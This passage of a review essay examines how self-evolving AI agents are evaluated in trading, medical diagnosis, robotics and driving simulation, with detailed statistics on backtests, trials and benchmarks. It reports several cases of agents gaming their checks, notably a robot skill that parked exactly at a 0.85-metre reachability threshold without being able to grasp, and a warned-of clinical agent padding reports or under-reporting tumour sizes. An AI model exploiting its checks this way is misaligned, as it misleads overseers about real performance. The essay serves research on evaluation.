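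In a harder test, Li, Wang and Ma checked whether a corrected backtest better predicts which models will do well later. Across 11 models, the average rank correlation between Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and in 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with FinCAD, but fell to 0.55 when they hid the names and to 0.48 when they used a stronger warning in the prompt. Neither of those simpler fixes looks adequate. FinCAD's gain is small, though, and disappeared when they left out Qwen2.5-14B. They tested only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with one random seed. FinCAD also needs the model's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide, and at a fixed strength it lowered one model's accuracy on school maths by 21 points.

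A self-evolving agent can also store market history outside its weights. Suppose it trades through 2021, writes down that a certain rule lost money that year, and then starts 2021 again with its notes. It has then seen the test period, even if its language model was never trained on data from that year. A point-in-time model wouldn't fix this. The agent has to trade through the period only once, or start each run with empty notes.

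### Agents that search for strategies

Some agents propose trading rules instead of trading directly. They backtest each rule and use the result to propose the next. The more rules an agent tries, the more likely it is that one will backtest well by chance. *Auto-Alpha* (2026), which describes one such system, acknowledges this risk of selection bias.

A coding mistake can do more damage in such a loop than in a single backtest. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake in an early version of its system. One agent wrote the code for new features, the quantities from which a model predicts prices, and a second agent checked them for look-ahead bias. The second agent approved a feature that divided the number of shares traded so far that day by a daily total, because it seemed to use only past data.

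The code divided the number of shares traded so far by the total for the whole day, including the hours still to come. If 2 million shares had been traded by 11 a.m., the feature would be 0.5 on a day that ended with 4 million and 0.2 on a day that ended with 10 million. The feature therefore gave the model information about the afternoon's trading volume. The predictions looked far better than those from comparable features, but the advantage vanished when the team split the data cleanly. A manual audit then found the mistake. If no one had noticed it, the loop would have stored the feature as a success and built on it.

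Guo and colleagues decided that one language model reviewing another's code wasn't a reliable safeguard, because both can misread it in the same way. In the redesigned system, the agent builds features by combining operations from a fixed list instead of writing code. Each operation reads only current or earlier data, so any combination of them does too. People still have to write those operations correctly and make sure the data's timestamps are right.

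Gençay's August 2026 study uses similar restrictions and also logs every strategy the agent tries. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for large US stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy traded on reversals, using recent price moves and trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. But with 102 trials in the log, the threshold was 1.21 and the DSR was 0.86. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7% in total, while holding the stocks returned 40.8%.

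The PBO for that search was only 0.01. The winner kept its rank among the candidates in different parts of the data, but most of those candidates lost money. A low PBO shows that the chosen strategy was one of the better candidates, but it may still be a poor strategy.

Claude Sonnet 5 did no better with the same budget. Its best strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.44 to −0.33. Gençay also ran his own gold trading system through the tests. It earned 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when gold rose 257%.

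To test whether statistics could detect a leak, Gençay added a feature that contained the next day's return. It produced a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, with a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of 1.00. The DSR corrects for the number of trials and can't detect that a strategy uses future data. Testing on a held-out period doesn't expose the leak either if that period also contains it. The restrictions on the agent's tools are therefore necessary as well as the log, though they don't remove what the language models may have learned about those years in training.

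None of the agents' strategies passed, but the tests would also reject many good ones. In five shorter searches with GPT-4.1, every winning strategy made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. All five still failed, with DSRs of 0.15 to 0.29. Four years of data can't confirm a Sharpe ratio much below 1, so these strategies may have been good. Three of the five were nearly identical, so their similar results are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be. The agents could use only prices and trading volumes, so the study doesn't show whether an agent that reads news would do better.

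### Tests on live markets

Live trading avoids memorised history because future prices don't exist yet. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a 2026 report by the laboratory that built the agents, covers two large deployments. In the first, 3,505 users put real cryptocurrency into accounts that agents traded for 21 days. In the second, from June to August 2026, the agents mostly traded simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. Neither group of agents showed any ability to predict the direction of prices, and the second lost money.

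Over 21 days the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 4, so an excellent strategy could easily have lost money. The thousands of accounts reduce this error less than independent accounts would, because they all used the same language model to trade the same 12 tokens in the same three weeks. The results are good evidence against spectacular profits, but provide little evidence of whether the agents have modest skill. Over three months the standard error is still about 2, which is too large to detect modest skill.

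Other recent tests also show little sign of profit. In *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for trading options, typical returns were negative in every task, and only one difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a live contest, begun in November 2025, in which agents trade US stocks every hour with $10,000 of simulated money. It finds that models with good financial knowledge often struggle to trade profitably.

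*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) also objects that nobody can repeat a live test. In addition, the same model can make very different trades from one run to the next, even on settings meant to remove randomness. Running several copies side by side would measure that randomness, but only a longer test would make the results depend less on the particular months, and a self-evolving agent may have changed a great deal by then.

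### The best evidence in favour

The strongest result comes from the redesigned AQuA. Its agent searched for a neural network that predicts US share prices 30 minutes ahead. Guo and colleagues trained the candidates on data from 2010 to 2019, left out 2020 and reported results for 2021 to 2025. The final strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.5, which fell to about 2.0 in a stricter test that set every parameter using only earlier data. It made money in all five years, including 2022, when the market fell.

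Luck in the search is unlikely to explain this result. Over five years, the best of 100 strategies with no skill would be expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.1, and the best of 10,000 a ratio of about 1.7. The simulation is more doubtful, because a strategy that forecasts half an hour ahead may trade very often, and the test charges 0.02% for turnover but nothing separate for market impact. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that only the team's discipline kept the search from using the final test period. They didn't run the loop with its memory switched off, so the result is better evidence for the trading model than for self-improvement.

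*Profit Mirage* also reports favourable results for July 2024 to June 2025, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. Three existing agents (TradingAgents, HedgeAgents and FinRobot) each beat buy-and-hold on all six assets tested, five stocks and Bitcoin. Li, Zeng and colleagues' own system, FactFin, did better still. It uses the language model to write trading rules rather than to make each decision, and favours rules that respond when the data change. The model's memory of past prices can't easily explain these gains, but luck could have played a large part, since the test covered only one year and six hand-picked assets.

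Live trading could test AQuA's claim fairly quickly. If its true Sharpe ratio is 2, the ratio measured over one year should on average be two standard errors above zero. That year would also test the cost assumptions. Guo and colleagues have not yet validated AQuA in live trading.

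## What evidence is there for medical AI that keeps learning?

Clinical agents that learn from their own cases get better at diagnosing simulated patients and, in one study, patients in old hospital records. No such agent built on a language model appears to have been tested in a published trial in which it kept learning while helping to treat people.

Most of these agents leave the language model frozen and change only a memory of past cases and the lessons drawn from them.

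### Agent Hospital, step by step

Li, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Hospital*, built a virtual hospital in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. Its 32 departments cover 339 diseases. A doctor agent learns as follows:

1. The program makes a patient. It picks a disease, such as shingles, and a language model writes an age, medical history, symptoms and test reports to fit an online medical encyclopedia. Another agent checks that they do fit.
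2. The doctor agent reads the patient's details, history and symptoms, but not the name of the disease. It looks up similar past cases and any rules that apply, chooses tests, and gives a diagnosis and a treatment.
3. The program compares these decisions with the right ones, which it knows because it chose the disease.
4. If the agent was right, it stores the case. If not, it writes a rule to prevent the mistake and tries the same patient again. It keeps the rule only if the second attempt succeeds.
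5. After up to 20,000 patients in a department, the agent takes a test on 200 others.

With GPT-3.5 as the underlying model, accuracy on rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%. In the respiratory department, accuracy started at about 66%, rose quickly over the first 10,000 patients and then slowly up to 50,000. The agents also improved on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have one right answer, although Li and colleagues describe this as a real-world evaluation. The agents read medical textbooks between patients, which may explain part of the exam gain.

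Step 4 is a weak filter. The agent writes its rule after seeing the right answer, so a rule that does little more than point to that answer can pass. Checking the rule on one patient also can't show whether it will make the agent's answers worse for other patients.

### What the simulated patients leave out

The same encyclopedia and kind of program produced both the training and test patients. An agent could therefore improve by learning how a language model tends to describe rheumatic heart disease, as well as by learning medicine. Real patients may have two diseases at once, forget when the pain began or stop taking their tablets. A real hospital also has no equivalent of step 3, because nobody chooses a patient's disease in advance.

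Later simulations fix some of this. Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal (2025) objected that doctor agents in earlier simulations received a complete report on each patient, so in *MedAgentSim* the doctor agent gets a test result only if it asks for that test. Adding a memory of past cases raised the agent's accuracy on 106 cases from 59.4% to 65.1%, which is six more correct diagnoses, and with a smaller model the gain was five.

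Simulated patients can also behave differently from real ones. *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution* (2024) trained patient agents to stand in for the people who play patients in medical schools, and found that the agents sometimes answered unfamiliar questions inappropriately.

The best evidence on what such agents learn comes from *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026), which separated learning from repetition. The doctor agent, running on a fairly weak model called Qwen-Turbo, went through 500 simulated outpatients without a memory, then three times with a memory that carried over between passes. Zhang then gave it 200 new cases.

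| Condition | Cases | Fully correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 500 | 9.2% |
| First pass with memory | Same 500 | 13.6% |
| Second pass | Same 500 | 27.6% |
| Third pass | Same 500 | 34.2% |
| No memory | 200 new | 26.0% |
| Memory from the three passes | 200 new | 29.5% |

The agent's accuracy on the original cases rose by 25 points, but only 4.4 of those came on the first pass. On new cases the gain was 3.5 points, or seven patients, which wasn't statistically significant. Most of the improvement probably came from recalling patients the agent had already seen. Experience did reduce the number of steps it took per new patient, from 6.6 to 5.7.

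Treatment choices seem to improve less than diagnosis. In *OpenHospital* (2026), another simulation, diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training, while agreement with the reference treatment rose from 58.5% to 61.5%.

### From exam questions to randomised trials

Medical evidence usually builds up through several stages. The order is rough, and a physician panel can score work from any of them.

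| Stage | What it adds | What it leaves open | Self-evolving systems that have reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Medical knowledge | Whether the system can gather the facts itself | Agent Hospital |
| Simulated cases | Asking questions and ordering tests | Whether real patients resemble the simulated ones | Agent Hospital, MedAgentSim, MedEvoEval, OpenHospital |
| Retrospective records | Real diseases and real test results | What other tests or treatments would have done | DxEvolve |
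| Physician panel | Expert judgement of the work | Whether the experts are right | DxEvolve and MedEvoEval, in part |
| Shadow mode | Current patients and incomplete data | How staff would respond to the advice | No language-model agent known |
| Prospective study | Use in actual care | Whether the system caused any change in outcomes | No language-model agent known |
| Randomised trial | A fair comparison of outcomes | Other hospitals and later versions | Some insulin pumps |

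Headlines can obscure whether a study was retrospective. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model diagnosed actual emergency patients at several points between triage and admission. The study was retrospective because doctors had already treated these patients.

DxEvolve is the most advanced of the self-evolving agents. Ren, Wang and colleagues built it from the records of patients with acute abdominal pain at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston (*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, 2026). The agent asks for examinations, blood tests and scans one at a time. After each case, it writes a lesson on how the patient presented, which tests to order and how to decide on a diagnosis.

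These lessons raised accuracy by an average of 9.1% across several underlying models on 400 patients the agent hadn't learned from. The lessons from Boston still added 5% at a Chinese military hospital, and 4.5% on two diseases the agent had never seen. These results are better evidence of learning than anything from the simulations. Nearly all the benefit came from the first 1,000 patients, and the next 1,000 added only 0.9%.

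Two clinicians also rated 40 of the lessons without knowing which were early and which were late. The late lessons averaged 4.47 out of 5 and the early ones 4.17. This suggests the lessons get somewhat better, but not that a hospital could safely use them without review.

DxEvolve's comparison with doctors is less informative. The agent scored 90.4% on 80 cases and the doctors 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The doctors had the whole record, while the agent had to ask for each item. In the main experiments, the agent's memory was also complete before testing began, so those experiments measured what it had already learned rather than what happens as it keeps learning.

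Much of this evidence comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, which also supplied the patients for the study of OpenAI's model and the training records for the AI Clinician. An agent could do well in all these evaluations because it suits the way that hospital orders tests and writes notes, so the Chinese result is more valuable than its size suggests.

Most deployed medical AI systems don't keep learning. *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare* (2026), a review of 148 references, finds that virtually all clinical language-model systems in use start each session with no memory of earlier patients. It describes fully developed agents with lasting memory as rare.

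Some automated insulin pumps, a narrower kind of medical system, do learn in use by adjusting their dosing to the wearer. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Bionic Pancreas Research Group, 2022) tested one that starts with only the wearer's body weight. After 13 weeks, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, had fallen from 7.9% to 7.3% in the 219 people who used the pump and stayed at 7.7% in the 107 who had standard care.

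This trial could evaluate an adaptive system because it tested the pump's procedure for adapting, which stayed fixed. Feedback was also fast, since a sensor measures glucose every few minutes. Each pump learned from one person, so the trial contained 219 separate learning trajectories, whereas a hospital agent with one shared memory would provide only one.

### Does medicine have enough checkable signals?

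*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* is optimistic that agents could learn from far more than insulin doses. It argues that medicine is unusually well suited to self-evolution because expert labels are scarce and disputed, while routine care produces many signals that a computer can check. It sorts these by how long they take to arrive:

- Consistency checks take milliseconds. For example, the tumour diameter in a report should match the outline drawn on the scan.
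- Checks of structure are also fast. A program can see whether a report fills in every required field and whether the follow-up interval is within the guideline.
- Later tests take days to months. A biopsy can confirm or refute what a radiologist saw on a scan.
- Outcomes, such as readmission or survival, take longest, and many things besides the agent's decision affect them.

The fast checks are weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. A report can measure one tumour consistently and miss another. The survey warns that an agent could satisfy such checks with empty boilerplate, or under-report the size of growths so that they look stable. The more informative signals arrive after the agent has handled many more patients, by which time it may have changed.

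Treatment decisions also determine which cases get labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people scanned have cancer, and an agent flags 100 people. Doctors biopsy those 100 and find cancer in 40. The other ten people with cancer don't get a biopsy, so the results include the agent's 60 false alarms but not the cancers it missed. Learning from these results pushes the agent to flag fewer people, at least until the missed patients fall ill.

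Contested diagnoses also make these systems hard to check, because there is no agreed answer to compare their output with. Sepsis, for instance, has no single definitive test, and its definition has changed over time. An agent that learns from one hospital's labels is learning that hospital's judgments, which other hospitals may not share.

Clinical guidelines offer a partial way to check a model's diagnoses. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) assume that checking an answer in high-stakes fields is harder than producing one, which is the opposite of the survey's premise. Their system, GLEAN, uses a language model to rate how well each step of a diagnosis fits the relevant guidelines. It then adds up the evidence across steps and converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

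GLEAN's AUROC was above 0.94 on three diseases. AUROC is the chance that a correct diagnosis gets a higher score than a wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Using GLEAN to choose among several attempts raised an agent's accuracy from 55.6% to 77.5%. Without guidelines, the judge's ratings didn't reliably separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

This gives the survey some support, since written medical knowledge can provide a much better signal than a model's unaided opinion. But GLEAN needed cases with known diagnoses to set its probabilities, and it used diseases with good guidelines. Nobody has shown that the signal stays accurate when an agent spends months learning to score well on it. For now, these checks look better suited to rejecting bad changes than to proving that a change helps patients.

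### Two strong results for systems that did not learn in use

One study published in 2026 was larger than any test of a self-evolving agent, and another from that year was more rigorous, but neither tested a system that kept learning from its patients.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue and choose the next test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the benchmark used to test it, which contains 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts each case with a short summary, and a second model reveals further findings only on request.

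In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO got 83% of these cases right. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, general physicians got 22% without reference materials and 36% with them. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The study didn't include specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish patient outcomes. A study with real patients is planned or under way, again at Beth Israel Deaconess.

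An update could change the 83% considerably, because the score belongs to one combination of model and panel. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the gains came largely from better underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. After an update, the original result would still show that this way of organising a model can work. Microsoft could rerun the 304 cases on a new version fairly cheaply, but if that version had stored lessons from those cases, the rerun would partly measure how well it remembered them, as MedEvoEval's repeated passes did.

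The other study is a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In half the screenings, AI scored the mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. In the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload with AI.

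After the AI is updated, the trial would still be good evidence that a screening programme can safely use AI to decide how many radiologists read each image. It wouldn't show that the new version finds 80.5% of cancers. Running the new version on the stored mammograms would be a useful check, because the AI's score doesn't alter the image. But if it flagged a woman whom nobody had recalled, the records might not show whether she had cancer at the time.

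The trial also shows how hard it would be to detect a small harm. Its 106,000 women were too few to confirm a 12% difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings. If an update made those cancers 12% more common, a single hospital would almost certainly not notice from its own figures.

### Drift, and what updating does to a model

A frozen model can also get worse because the hospital around it changes. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care and tested them on later years. After the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, one model's AUROC fell by 0.29, a drop that can bring a good predictor close to guessing. When the researchers grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, for example by combining all the ways of recording heart rate, AUROC fell by only 0.06.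 Much of the drop had come from new labels for the same measurements rather than from changes in the patients.

Retraining a medical model on newer data can do harm if the model has influenced that data. Suppose the model warns that a patient may die, and doctors act on the warning and save her. Her record now links her danger signs with survival, so retraining the model on records like hers will make it predict a lower risk of death for patients with those signs.

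Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. They set a model to catch 90% of deaths and retrained it once after doctors had acted on its warnings. Its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the warnings and how well their actions worked. A self-evolving system that updates after every few patients could repeat this cycle many times.

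Zhang's MedEvoEval includes a small test of how agents handle drift. Partway through a sequence of 500 cases, the mix of symptoms and tests shifts, and later it shifts back. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Before the shift | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 0.238 | 0.345 | 0.242 |
| With memory | 0.230 | 0.348 | 0.277 |

In the second row, the agent without memory improved almost as much as the agent with memory, so the improvement probably reflects easier cases in the middle rather than adaptation to new ones. A benefit from memory appears only in the later cases, and it is small.

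Zhang also retested the agent on earlier stages after it had finished learning. Its average score fell by only 0.009, so it had forgotten little overall, but it could have become worse on rare diseases without much change in the average. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* recommends a locked set of rare cases for this reason. It also recommends pausing learning when the agent's patients drift too far from a fixed reference group, but gives no threshold.

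## How are robots that learn from their own experience evaluated?

A robotics team can usually see within minutes whether a robot has done its job, while a hospital may wait months for a patient's outcome. But physical trials are slow, so most tests are small, often too small to show whether a robot has improved or succeeded by chance.

### How a robot improves from practice

π∗0.6, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, controls a pair of robot arms. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, then had it practise folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. A round of practice goes like this:

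1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times. During some attempts an operator watches and takes over by remote control if the robot makes a serious mistake.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the value function, learns from the attempts to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts count as very long ones.
4. The value function gives each action a score called its advantage. This is the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps, minus the steps the robot actually took.
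5. The team retrains the robot's model on all the data, with a label showing whether each action's advantage was above a threshold. Operators' corrections always get the "good" label. When the robot next works, its model receives the "good" label as an input, so it favours the kind of action that earned it.

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The prediction has fallen by 80 in 50 steps, so the advantage is +30. If the prediction had fallen only to 380, the advantage would be −30, even if the robot went on to succeed. The model can therefore learn from the good parts of a failed attempt and the slow parts of a successful one.

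The table shows three of the experiments, each with two rounds of practice. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Practice per round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Assemble boxes | 600 seconds | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling; throughput fell after one round but had doubled after two |
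| Fold one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success after two rounds |

On espresso and a harder laundry task, throughput more than doubled and failures fell by about half. Much of the throughput gain probably came from speed, because halving failures from 20% to 10%, for example, would raise throughput by only an eighth. The 97% result is the least general, because the robot practised and was tested with a single orange shirt that always started in the same position.

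Human raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, which Amin and colleagues combined into one verdict. People's verdicts also supplied the training signal, so the evaluation wouldn't expose a bias common to both, such as leniency about crooked folds.

People also reset the scene after attempts and decided when to retrain, so π∗0.6 is only partly self-evolving. *Self-evolving Embodied AI* (Feng, Wang and Zhu, 2026) states that no existing system achieves the full loop it describes, which includes changes to the robot's own hardware.

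### Why are real trials scarce?

Real trials are the main evidence about a robot because they include friction, bent cardboard and odd reflections that a simulator may get wrong. They are also slow: one round of box practice took 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 160 hours of robot time, plus time to lay out fresh cardboard. Someone usually has to watch for dangerous movements.

Small differences in the set-up can also distort a comparison. Grippers wear down, cameras shift and the light changes during the day. If a team tests the old version in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, it has tested them under different conditions.

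Toyota Research Institute's LBM team ran 1,800 real trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) to test whether robots do better when trained on hundreds of tasks than on one. The team later discovered that a coding error had wrongly scaled some of the training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team checked the error's effect in simulation. The corrected model performed about the same in normal conditions and better in unfamiliar ones.

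### What can 50 trials show?

If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts, its measured success rate is 80%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.8, *n* is 50 and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 67% to 89%.

Suppose the robot practises and its successes rise from 40 to 45 in 50 attempts. The measured gain is 10 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24, so the practice may have had no effect. A team would need about 200 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 80% to 90%, and about 900 of each to detect a rise to 85%. At ten minutes a trial, the smaller test would take about 67 hours.

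Testing the difference directly is better than checking whether two intervals overlap. If the second version had succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its interval would be 87% to 99%, which slightly overlaps the first version's, even though the difference between 40 and 48 successes is statistically significant.

When a team picks the version with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the version's true success rate, an effect called the winner's curse. For example, if a team tests ten versions in 50 trials each, and all ten have a true success rate of 80%, the highest score will be about 88% on average.

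These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Ten attempts from each of five starting positions may provide much less information than one attempt from each of 50. The calculations also cover only one trained copy of the model. Another copy trained on the same data might do better or worse, and the Toyota team acknowledges that its study didn't measure this. The team found that many of its effects showed up only with more trials than robotics papers normally use, and warns that many of those papers may be measuring noise.

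### Who, or what, does the testing?

The Toyota study is a good example to follow for a test in one laboratory. For each starting position, the evaluator ran every competing model once, in random order, without knowing which was which. An overlay on the camera image showed where to put the objects, so each model started from nearly the same scene. The evaluator answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts.

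The team ran 50 trials per model on each task. In normal conditions, the models that had broad training followed by further training on the task itself clearly beat the single-task models on two of three familiar tasks. They also did better when the team pooled results across the tasks. The models did not learn during testing, but the same design would suit comparing a robot before and after practice.

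The trials measure real performance directly, but the success rates may not carry over to a customer's kitchen. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, because differences between models are easier to see at that level than near 0% or 100%. The team therefore puts more weight on which model did better than on the rates themselves.

*RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators in different places choose their own tasks instead of using a fixed scene. They run two robot models on each task and record which they prefer, and a program combines the preferences into a ranking. In more than 600 comparisons of seven models, this method ranked the models more accurately than conventional testing at a central site. The variety of tasks and places probably explains the improvement, since a model can't rank highly just because it suits one laboratory's table and lighting.

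Seven models make 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons would give about 29 per pair if spread evenly. One model would have to win about 20 of the 29 to rule out that the two are equally good. The ranking can be somewhat more precise than this because it also uses indirect evidence: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A is probably better than C. But a ranking doesn't show how often the best model succeeds. Collecting the comparisons also takes time, and the models have to stay the same until it is finished.

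Automated testing could provide far more trials. In *ENPIRE*, coding agents improve a real robot in a loop that resets the scene, runs the robot, checks the outcome and revises the next attempt. According to the summary in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), the agents reached near-perfect success on tasks that need dexterity.

How well an automated test predicts real performance depends on its checker. Suppose a camera-based checker misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time would score about 93%. Such errors are fairly harmless if they stay constant, but a robot that learns from the checker may learn to exploit them, for example by holding a cup where it only appears to the camera to be on the shelf. People would need to recheck a random sample of the verdicts after each round of learning.

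A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight. The Toyota team modelled its simulated scenes on its own robot stations and set out real objects to match the simulated starting positions. In both simulation and real trials, broadly trained models that received further training on the task did better than single-task models. Without that further training, the broadly trained model was statistically level with the single-task models in simulation but worse in real trials under normal conditions.

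The success rates also differed, with robots doing better in reality than in simulation at turning a mug upright and at moving a kiwi fruit to the centre of a table. For the mug, the simulator's time limit was probably too short, since applying the same limit to the real trials lowered their success rate to a similar level. The team couldn't explain the kiwi result. Only three tasks ran in both settings, which is too few to say how well this simulator predicts real performance in general.

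Robots can also practice in simulation. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to discover robot skills in simulation and reports initial evidence that the skills carry over to a different, real robot. With these skills, a language model processed and wrote less text to program the real robot. This reduction in programming effort is useful, but it doesn't show how often the robot succeeds.

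### 57 accepted changes and no successes

Wang's own study is the robotics case in the census by Chen, Zhu and Zheng. Coding agents worked on a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. The agents studied images of failed attempts, rewrote the robot's skills and installed outside models for tasks such as planning a grasp.

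To be accepted, a change had to fix a recorded failure when the system replayed it. The system then compared the changed version with the old one on new scenes and on a task the agent hadn't seen. It accepted 57 changes. The robot never completed the fridge task in 486 attempts or a cabinet task in 256. It put an object in a sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but an earlier step had failed in nine of those 14. Most of the sink successes were accidents in which the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object fell in.

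The tests were weaker than they sound. For 22 of the accepted changes, the new version neither won nor lost any comparison on new scenes. If the old version already performed perfectly on those scenes, the rule required no improvement, so a change could be accepted based only on how it handled a failure the agent had already studied. The comparisons were also noisy. When Wang reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions had differed, 16 of the differences didn't recur.

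One test counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm, whether or not the arm could grasp it. The agent's skill learned to park the robot almost exactly at that distance, with 276 recorded successes between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. From there, the arm couldn't reach the object to grasp it.

Even a real improvement could have no visible effect, because the task is a chain of steps. Wang expresses this as

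gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at that step × chance of completing the rest

In the later rounds, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and only 0.9% got through the first five. A perfect sixth step would therefore have raised the success rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. In round 118 the system accepted a grasp that had done better in repeated comparisons on unseen scenes, but the next 60 attempts at the three tasks still all failed.

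The same problem would affect a much better robot. If each of 15 steps works 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 21% of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to 23%, and a team would need about 5,000 trials of each version to detect the difference reliably. The team therefore has to test steps separately, but it can only confirm that the improvements together make the whole task succeed more often by having the robot attempt the whole task.

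The most common obstacle was finding the top shelf. The robot's recognition models could detect shelves but not identify the top one, so the agent wrote geometric rules instead. The resulting skill grew to 3,056 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. The agent tried to fix the problem 27 times, but its changes always worked on one of two recorded scenes and never on the other. A vision-language model that Wang tried separately picked the right shelf in all four test images. The system later installed such models, but the robot's skills never used them.

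One clear success for the agents came after Wang corrected the evaluator to report that the condiments were out of view. An agent then requested a model for choosing where to look, fixed a bug in it and built a working search skill. Wang concludes that the tests and the surrounding software limited the robot more than the agents' ability did. People made 113 repairs to that software, about two for every accepted change.

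This explanation is plausible, but one run can't establish it, especially since Wang switched language models partway through and changed the tests many times. The 486 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the robot kept practising in the same four scenes. The fridge and cabinet results were identical in every round from 90 to 102.

### Recorded traffic doesn't react

Companies can test driving software on recorded drives, much as traders test strategies on old share prices. They record what a car's sensors detect while a person drives, then run new software on the recording. This is a good test of whether the software notices a cyclist but a much weaker test of how it drives, because steering or braking differently from the person would change what the sensors detect, while noticing a cyclist would not.

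In the simplest kind of replay, the software proposes a movement at each moment and a program compares it with what the human driver did. The next moment starts from the human driver's position, whatever the software proposed. Suppose the software steers the car 10 centimetres too far left every second. The replay shows a series of 10-centimetre errors, which look minor. On a road, the car would be 2 metres off course after 20 seconds and probably partly in the next lane.

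A more realistic replay moves the car as the software directs, but the other vehicles still follow their recorded paths. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with another car 30 metres behind at the same speed. The software brakes at 4 metres per second squared where the human driver didn't. The recorded car behind keeps its speed and hits it after about 3.9 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked. The replay can also leave out collisions that might really happen. If the software changes lanes abruptly, a real driver might swerve into a third car, but the replay won't include that crash because the recorded cars don't react.

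A closed-loop simulator fixes this by using rules or a learned model to make the other drivers react. The results are reliable only if those reactions are realistic. If simulated drivers always brake in time for a car that cuts in, aggressive software will look safe. Software that learns in the simulator may become more aggressive, much as Wang's robot learned to park at the edge of the permitted distance.

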